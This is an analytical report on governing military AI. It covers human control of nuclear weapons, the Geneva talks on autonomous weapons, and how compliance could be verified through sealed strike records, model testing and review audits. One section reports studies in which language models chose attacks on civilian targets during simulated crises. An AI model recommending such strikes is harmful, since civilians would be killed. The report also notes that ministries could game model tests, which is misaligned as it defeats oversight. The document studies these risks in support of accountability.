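China's foreign ministry did not give these reasons in its account of the summit. It called for weapon systems to "always remain under human control" and for the United Nations to help set the rules. Georgetown University researchers cited by Hiebert studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found prototypes of AI meant to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Other governments have no way to check whether China is keeping a person in control of all of them.

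### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over other weapons. In a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States pledged to keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The three governments described this as long-standing policy, so the pledge did not require any of them to act differently.

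The first version of the Political Declaration contained a similar sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, but the State Department left it out of the version that countries endorsed in November 2023. Governments later agreed in Seoul to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

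China did not endorse the Seoul text but accepted a narrower statement two months later. Presidents Xi Jinping and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China's summary of the meeting made the same point. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that Beijing had previously resisted any public declaration on the subject. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, whereas the 2022 pledge also covers the warnings and advice that inform it.

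The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said of the Lima statement that neither country had been about to hand control to AI, and that the principle was "a good place to start". The promise required little of either leader, and was perhaps a useful opening for talks about harder questions.

Governments have been reluctant to go further. An expert commission set up through the REAIM process recommended a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, but the A Coruña text left the subject out. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state also voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear forces. These states may still support human control, but the vote suggests that they prefer to choose the wording themselves. The US Senate's defence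 committee has proposed a statute on nuclear launches, but it would bind only the United States.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

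The table compares Bessent's version, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), with the version from China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| | Bessent's account | Xinhua's account |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Television interview | Written report on the Chinese government's website |
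| Status | Both leaders agreed | Xi said what the two countries should do |
| Subject | Military decisions and operations | AI in general |
| Human role | Humans "involved" | AI "under human control" |

The accounts are compatible, since AI that always remained under human control would include military AI. But Xinhua's report only weakly supports Bessent's account. Xi had already called for human control over AI at the White House two months earlier, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), so his words in Shenzhen don't show that the leaders agreed on anything new. Trump warned at the same meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

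Bessent also described the agreement in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first version would apply to each lorry on a list of targets. It might also rule out the US Army's drone for the jammed valley, depending on whether choosing the valley beforehand counts as involvement. The last version is so weak that Trump's order to attack Iran would have satisfied it for the whole campaign, whatever the software did afterwards.

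Even the first version requires only that a person be "involved", which the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would satisfy.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent does not run the armed forces, and the Pentagon is not known to have issued any order to carry it out. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could put an agreement in writing.

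### Have the declarations changed anything?

Voluntary declarations could plausibly spread good practice, since a defence ministry with no AI policy can adopt a ready-made list of measures and learn from others at the meetings. However, no state is publicly known to have changed a policy because it endorsed one of these texts. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to an existing Pentagon principle and note that it closely resembles one of NATO's, so many endorsers had already made the same promise elsewhere. Britain published JSP 936 a year after endorsing the US declaration, but the directive's principles date from 2022. Australia's defence AI policy came out a month after the A Coruña summit, probably too soon for the summit to have prompted it. The declarations may still have had some unnoticed influence in countries that publish less.

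Declarations may also make misconduct more embarrassing. The refusals in A Coruña are some evidence for this, because a government has little reason to avoid a text it expects everyone to ignore. But when an American missile hit the school in Minab, Human Rights Watch based its criticism on the law of war, not on the Political Declaration, whose principles are so general that they are hard to cite against anyone. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, predicts that the United States, China, Britain and India will apply similar-sounding principles quite differently.

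The best argument for voluntary declarations is that they can lead to binding law. In the 1990s several countries stopped exporting anti-personnel landmines before most of the world agreed to ban them in 1997. The United States was among the first to stop its exports but never joined the treaty. Military AI is at a much earlier stage. South Korea and the Netherlands built on their REAIM work to propose a resolution at the United Nations, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The General Assembly adopted it in 2024. A second resolution, adopted in 2025, called for three days of informal discussion in Geneva. Neither resolution is binding, and treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons are taking place separately.

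The clearest case of a declaration becoming an enforceable instruction comes from the United States. While Biden's instruction to follow the Political Declaration was in force, an official who ignored it would have been disobeying the president. This is weak evidence about whether declarations influence other countries, because the United States wrote this one itself. Trump also did not need to consult the other endorsers before he cancelled the instruction.

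## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could turn some of the promises in the voluntary declarations into law. Governments have been discussing one on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty meant to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately.

### How the convention works

The convention is a framework whose detailed rules are in five protocols, including those on mines and incendiary weapons. A protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The laser protocol is an encouraging precedent because governments banned the weapons before any army had used them.

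The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol, even one it would never join. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a report in The Guardian that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its newest protocol, from 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war. The convention has no inspectors, and a party can leave with a year's notice.

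Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the discussions. The experts agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, but for years could not agree on a definition. In 2023 the parties asked them for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the contents of an agreement that might or might not be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and revised it repeatedly over the next two years. The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, and the convention's review conference took it up in November.

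### What the draft covers

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version that states had at the start of 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, so the description would cover the US Army's drone for the jammed valley.

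The September version excludes attacks in which the people responsible choose the specific target, or group of targets, and the timing. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained before the experts adopted the wording that a group means something like a particular formation those people have identified, not a class of objects from which the weapon chooses. This is close to the distinction in Directive 3000.09. But In den Bosch also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, whereas intention matters under the directive, so it is unclear whether the Geneva text would cover the semi-autonomous Altius drone.

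The definition does not cover decision-support systems, such as the program that ranked the vegetable lorry, because they do not attack anything themselves. The wording on target groups might matter, however, if the officer approved all sixty entries in half an hour and sent a swarm of drones to find and hit them. According to In den Bosch, the people behind an attack must have determined the group "themselves". A critic could say that the software had determined it, which would make the swarm an autonomous weapon. The army would reply that the officer adopted the list by approving it, and nothing in the chair's explanation rules out that argument.

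### Prohibitions and human control

Most of the draft's prohibitions repeat humanitarian law. For example, states may not use autonomous weapons to attack civilians, or use weapons that are inherently indiscriminate. The December version also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

The sections on human control are more practical. The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. States should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and either be able to deactivate it or build in a self-destruct or self-disabling mechanism. The Army could probably meet these conditions without anyone approving the launcher that the drone hit, because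 the drone's flight is limited to two hours and a fixed valley, and a fuse disables it afterwards.

States removed several stronger provisions during 2026. The table follows some of them into the September report.

| Provision | Earlier in the drafting | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Not in the December or July drafts | Absent |
| Use against military objects only | In December, gone by July | Absent |
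| No making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | Included until 3 September | Absent |
| Weapons must work predictably and reliably | Included | Deleted on the last day |
| A person reviews targets that AI has identified | Included | Deleted on the last day |
| Limits on target type, duration and area | Included | Kept |
| Measures against automation bias | Included | Kept |

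The loss of the second provision matters for the lorry driver. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted autonomous weapons to be used only against targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers but returns to normal service before the strike. A lorry that carries rockets is also a military target only because of its use. The rule would have barred an army from sending an autonomous drone to find and attack such lorries, however good its camera was.

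The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it thought that in almost any realistic battle they would risk unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer himself. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He suggested future negotiators could return to the paragraph.

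The last-day deletions were more contentious. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, summarises a Washington Post investigation into the closed session. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with their changes. Xinhua has an obvious interest in a story that embarrasses Washington, but Austria said something similar in public the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria telling a meeting that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

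Some governments had a legal reason to object, since "predictable" and "reliable" are not established terms in humanitarian law. But the Post noted that Directive 3000.09 contains provisions similar to several that the diplomats deleted. The Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive, which may be why American officials accept such wording at home and resist it in a text that could become a treaty.

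The September report is not binding. Türkiye put on record that even the word "must" in the report only reflects duties each state already has. The December draft left investigations of possible violations to each state's "internal mechanisms", with no role for outside inspectors and no duty to show other governments the evidence. It also set no penalty for a breach.

### The review conference in November

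The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over procedure. Russia blocked the agenda, and the parties never adopted one. 日本時事新聞 compares several proposals for what the experts should do next with the final decision.

| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
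| Compromise with majority support | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording changed through the final night. On Friday afternoon delegates were considering a "framework protocol", though few seemed to know what that meant. It became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text on the screen still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations. Both phrases were gone by half past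 three.

The parties finished on 21 November. They asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that specifies how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The experts must also consider whether that law needs further development and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. They will meet for two five-day sessions in 2027, the first starting on 1 March.

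The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", Jurist reports. It does move the talks forward, because the experts previously had only to collect elements for an agreement and now have to write the agreement itself. The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate a binding one. Any state can still block the harder decisions, because the experts need consensus for their recommendation in 2028 and the parties would need it again to adopt a protocol. Twenty states would then have to join before the protocol took effect.

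### Why governments disagree

Support for binding rules has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will. By August 2026 the number was over 70, including 66 parties to the convention, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group counted 98 during the November conference, but that figure included states that were merely open to a binding agreement.

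Austria argued in September that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way and weaken it for everyone. Others see a gap in accountability, because humanitarian law places duties on states and people but not on machines (bdnews24, 2026). Austria's argument is stronger. Commanders are already responsible for their attacks, but governments disagree about how much a commander needs to know when a drone will choose the target an hour later.

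The United States gave its reasons in a paper dated 4 November. It argued that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is fair, since a protocol that sets technical standards in 2028 might be out of date before it takes effect. But governments can abandon a non-binding document as quickly as they adopt it, as Trump did with Biden's nine prohibitions.

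Russia went further, telling the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for any additional restrictions and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. On that view, a state could say it controlled a weapon because it had decided to launch it, and other states would have no standard for objecting.

CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the outcome. Israel has said much less publicly about its reasons in 2026. In earlier years it argued that existing law was sufficient, and during the drafting it asked for a qualifier to prevent "an overly broad interpretation" of one passage, according to a United Nations transcript.

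China's position is harder to establish. It told the September meeting that it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. It has previously supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would apply only to weapons with several extreme features, such as being impossible to stop once launched. Such a ban would probably not cover the Army's drone or most weapons that China is likely to build.

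The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which needs only a majority to act, voted 163 to 5 on 29 October to urge the convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among the nine countries that abstained.

### A treaty outside the convention

Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments have done this twice before. In 1996 the convention's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing governments to write a ban themselves. Those governments finished the Mine Ban Treaty within a year. Norway led a similar effort that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty.

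The mine and cluster munition treaties achieved a good deal even though some countries stayed out. More than 160 states joined the mine treaty and destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 110 joined the cluster munition treaty, and by the end of 2023 they had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013, although later wars pushed them up again. The treaties also had some effect on countries that didn't join. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016, citing the political climate as well as weak orders.

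That influence was weakest during a major war. Russia has used both cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024, even though Ukraine belonged to the mine treaty.

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the cluster treaty. Later that year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty, because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia. A country already at war cannot leave the mine treaty until the fighting ends. Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which its text does not provide for.

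The mine ban treaty still has wide support, with more than 160 members, and the five countries that left all border Russia. They also had to give six months' notice and explain their decision publicly. But their departures suggest that a ban is least durable for countries that have come to want the weapon and face an enemy that never gave it up. Many governments would be in that position from the start of a ban on autonomous weapons. Ukraine and its neighbours are unlikely to give up drones that keep working when Russia jams their radio links. Mines were also easier to ban because most armies could do without them and inspectors could count them. An autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software, which makes a breach much harder to detect.

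Supporters of a separate treaty could still restore the ban on targeting people and the limit to military objects without American or Russian consent. Such rules would be worth having if they discouraged exports or made the weapons harder to justify, even if the largest armies ignored them. A treaty that banned only anti-personnel systems would probably keep more of its supporters than one that also restricted drones built to hit tanks, because fewer armies would have to give up something they consider essential.

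It is unclear how many governments would join negotiations outside the convention, since the 163 votes in October were for negotiations inside it. South Africa wants a binding treaty but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, because separate forums could deepen the divisions between states. 日本時事新聞 points out that a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan's forces but not those of the neighbours it worries about.

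Governments that write their own treaty could also cover decision-support systems, which the Geneva mandate leaves out, but fewer countries would probably join. Britain is building its own targeting network and NATO has bought Maven, so many of the countries that might accept limits on drones would be asked to restrict software they have just paid for.

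## How compliance could be checked

Inspectors cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for an operator's command or attacks by itself, because the difference may lie only in its software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that armed forces would consider inspecting the control program far too intrusive, and that a state could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

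When software only recommends targets and an officer approves them, a log of approvals does not show whether the officer thought about each target. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that checks must therefore cover the quality of oversight, including whether the officer had enough time and could see the underlying data.

### Sealed records of each attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a treaty that would require a person to decide on every attack and require states to keep evidence that someone had. This would avoid the problem of verifying software, because nobody would have to prove that a weapon was incapable of attacking by itself.

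The evidence depends on a hash, a short code computed from a digital file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The scheme has five steps:

1. The operator's console records what is on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box" on the console, so called because its design is public, stores a hash of this recording with the time of the command.
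3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation periodically collect the codes from both boxes. The army keeps the recordings.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the inspectors ask for the recording and compute its hash again. If the codes match, nobody has altered the recording since the attack.

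In Altmann's later version, inspectors would wait months before asking for a recording, so that it would no longer help the enemy. They could choose attacks to check at random or follow up signs of evasion, such as a swarm that split into more groups than a realistic number of operators could control.

Suppose an operator watches a lorry through a drone's camera, decides it is carrying rockets and orders a strike at 14:07:30. The drone fires two seconds later. The lorry was carrying vegetables, and another government alleges that no person made the decision. The table lists four possible results of an inspection.

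| What the inspectors find | What they can conclude | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The hashes match, and the command came before the shot | A registered console sent a command, and nobody edited the recording | Whether the operator looked properly, and whether the strike was lawful |
| The recording does not match its hash | Someone altered the recording or handed over the wrong one | What the original showed |
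| The drone recorded a shot but has no code from a console | There is no evidence of a human command | Whether jamming or a fault blocked the code |
| Neither box has any record of the strike | Very little | Whether the army used an unregistered drone |

The most serious weakness of checking logs is that they may leave events out. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains that a hash can show that nobody changed a log, but not that the log includes every event. Zhao's example is a firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. To check this, an auditor has to compare the agent's log with records the agent does not write, such as those of the mail gateway that every message passes through. For an army, the nearest equivalent might be the ammunition store's records. An inspector could compare the missiles issued and returned with the launches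 in the log, although the army could falsify both.

A thief who stole the codes could learn from the time stamps how many attacks the army had carried out and when. Gubrud and Altmann write that the thief would get only gibberish, but this is true only of the hashes.

The scheme also doesn't work for the US Army's drone in the jammed valley, which attacks without a command for each target. A government that allowed such drones could instead seal the mission plan, including its area, time limit and type of target, before launch and later check whether the drone had kept to it. However, the drone destroys its own log when it dives on a launcher. Altmann suggests that such weapons send their data to the console before impact, but jamming would prevent this.

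No army has publicly reported a trial. Altmann says engineers still need to build and test the equipment and study how states might cheat, and points to joint nuclear disarmament projects as a model. In one of them, Britain and Norway rehearsed the inspection of a mock warhead and developed a detector that gave only a yes-or-no answer, to keep the warhead's design secret. Finding a way for both sides to trust the same detector was harder, and glass boxes would raise the same difficulty.

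A simpler measure would help with software changes inside one country's forces. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that officials register the version of the model in each weapon and tie the legal review to that version. If the next check found a different version, the weapon could lose its authorisation. This would expose an army that had secretly added fuel lorries to a drone's targets, unless it restored the registered version before the check.

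### Testing models on the law of war

Independent testers could also examine a targeting model before an army uses it. Three recent studies ran tests of this kind on general-purpose language models. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about US military rules. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models recommend a course of action in scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran simulated crises in which one model played six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions for each country per turn.

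| | Johns and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Drinkall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of test | 519 questions | 136 scenarios | 90 simulations |
| Models | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| What the score measures | Correct answers | Recommendations that complied with the law | Simulations with at least one attack on a civilian target |
| Best model | 95.4% | 92.0% | 16.7% |
| Worst model | 81.1% | 31.0% | 66.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o tied for the highest score on the multiple-choice questions, but it attacked a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. This suggests that a model can answer questions about a rule correctly and still break it during a longer task. The result does not predict how often the model would suggest such an attack to a commander, because Drinkall's list of possible actions included strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. The models' choices also became more harmful as the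 crises went on. The average expected number of civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test made up of single questions would have missed this increase.

Li and colleagues found that compressing a model to run on a small computer in the field can sharply reduce its compliance with the law. The weakest model complied in 31.0 per cent of cases at normal precision but in only 7.5 per cent after heavy compression. A certificate for the full model would therefore be of little value for a compressed copy on a drone. They also found that how often a model refused military questions was a poor guide to how often it complied with the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1 per cent, but Claude complied more often.

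These scores should be treated with some caution. Three of the nine AI models tested in WARBENCH also marked the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers. Companies have since released stronger models, so the methods are now more useful than the rankings. None of the studies tested a model inside a working targeting system.

A model could answer every legal question correctly and still recommend bombing a vegetable lorry if its data described the lorry as a rocket launcher. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, argue that testers should examine the whole system, including the data, the screen, the officers and the pace of work. They cite a Pentagon report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. No independent party has verified the figure, and it does not show whether the officers made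 fewer mistakes.

A ministry could cheat by training its model on the test questions or by submitting a different version from the one in use. Testers could make this harder by keeping their questions secret, changing them often and checking the submitted version against a register.

### Measuring how carefully people review

Auditors can measure human review as well as software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, suggests indicators that would also suit a targeting cell. They include how long reviewers spend on each decision compared with the time available, how often they overrule the machine compared with its known error rate, and what share of deliberately planted errors they catch.

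Suppose the officer who receives sixty targets a night works for ten nights, and the software is wrong about one target in ten. His 600 entries contain about 60 mistakes. Auditors add 20 false entries, all lorries known to be civilian, and he rejects four. If the real mistakes are as hard to spot as the planted ones, he catches about 12 of them and approves about 48. With only 20 planted entries, though, his true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 6 and 44 per cent.

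The auditors would have to be certain that no planted target could reach a pilot. They could avoid the danger by replaying old cases in an exercise, but officers who know they are in an exercise may take more care.

Airport security offers a precedent for planted errors. In 2015, according to news reports, undercover government testers got mock weapons and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Records of how many bags each screener had checked would not have revealed these failures.

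The simpler measures are easier to misread. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight and recommends that auditors also read individual cases. In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues counted cadets as rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds. But the number of rounds suggests that this figure includes cases in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it. An auditor cannot tell whether someone disagreed with the AI without knowing what that person thought before seeing its advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, and that auditors examine a sample of the cases in which the two agreed.

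Review time can also be a misleading measure of compliance. In the pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure did not make experts follow wrong AI advice more often, but it may have made their accuracy suffer more when they did. A commander could also meet a minimum review time by telling officers to leave each file open for that long. A test of whether officers catch planted errors is harder to fake, provided nobody warns them.

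Testing the software may even make people less likely to check it. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the claim of testing gave the cadets no real reason for extra trust. An official certificate could have the same effect on an officer at headquarters.

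### Incident reports and inspectors

An incident repository, like the one in the US Senate committee's draft, depends on someone noticing a failure and reporting it. The best-known civilian example is the American aviation reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and controllers report mistakes in confidence, usually with some protection from penalties, and have filed more than two million reports. The system is good at identifying hazards, but because reporting is voluntary, it cannot show how common they are.

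Armed forces may not know what they have failed to report. The US-led coalition against Islamic State acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths, while Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, estimated at least 8,000. According to Shoker and Dorsey, Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran from the first 40 days of the 2026 war. An auditor could use Airwars' records to look for strikes missing from the repository. With access to the army's files, the auditor could also tell whether AI helped to choose a target, which Airwars cannot do.

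Inspectors with security clearances could compare the target file, the software's output and the officer's actions. Britain has independent inspectors, led by a senior judge, who examine the secret work of its intelligence agencies. In 2019 they concluded that MI5, the domestic security service, had handled some intercepted data unlawfully. But MI5 had known about the problem well before it told them, which is a good reason to let inspectors choose which files to examine. An army could still obstruct them with delays, incomplete files or a narrow definition of what they may see.

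Foreign inspections are much harder to arrange. American and Russian teams carried out more than 300 inspections under New START, their last nuclear arms treaty, before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. They never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

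Even a strong inspectorate mainly checks what states declare. By 2023 international inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile of chemical weapons, yet Syria had used such weapons after supposedly giving them up. Autonomous software would be easier to hide than chemicals. Some proposals for checking AI agreements rely on monitoring large computing facilities, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), small models may be enough for narrow military uses, and whistleblower programmes are more widely applicable. Much of the public evidence about Lavender came from officers who spoke without the protection of such a programme.

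### Is verification feasible?

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, called arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended research into ways of checking. The commission was right if verification means proving that no weapon has a hidden autonomous mode. Similar doubts had come up at the Geneva talks years earlier. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) responded to those doubts by arguing that a treaty could instead require human control of each attack, which inspectors can check afterwards.

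This is a good answer for a treaty that requires a person to approve every target, but the Geneva draft does not require that. A rival could still reasonably fear that a state would keep autonomous software in reserve, load it on the first day of a war and win an advantage long before anyone asked for a recording. Gubrud and Altmann expected large-scale testing of autonomous weapons to be hard to conceal. That is plausible for a new kind of swarm, but less so for a software update to a drone that an army already flies every day.

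They also observe that states have regularly respected some bans without verification, including those on blinding lasers and on bullets that expand in the body. However, armies had much less to gain from those weapons than they now expect to gain from autonomous drones.

A country can check its own forces more easily than it can check another state's. Its auditor only has to find out whether the army followed its rules in a sample of attacks, not prove that a capability is absent. The table compares what each method would require at home and between states.

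| Method | Domestic check | Check by other states |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | The ministry agrees or a law compels it; auditors see recordings of selected strikes | A treaty; states register weapons, accept devices on them and later reveal some recordings |
| Model tests | The ministry and supplier give access; testers learn the model's weaknesses | Both must trust foreign testers, who could learn how to fool the model |
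| Measures of review | Commanders cooperate or the ministry orders them to; auditors see error rates and staffing | Governments would reveal how fast their forces can attack |
| Incident repository | The ministry requires reports; its staff see failures and where they happened | Governments could agree to exchange summaries without technical details |
| Cleared inspectors | The ministry or legislature grants access; inspectors may see intelligence sources | Governments might allow visits to bases, but probably not access to target files |

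Domestic checks could start without a treaty, though they would not reassure a rival, and a government could weaken them by cutting the auditor's staff. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes before states agree on a ban, and a national audit office or a court could do the same for one country's forces. A ministry could then no longer edit a recording unnoticed after a bad strike. Unless the law gave the auditor a right to open the recording, the ministry could still refuse to release it, as the Pentagon has withheld its findings on the school in Minab.
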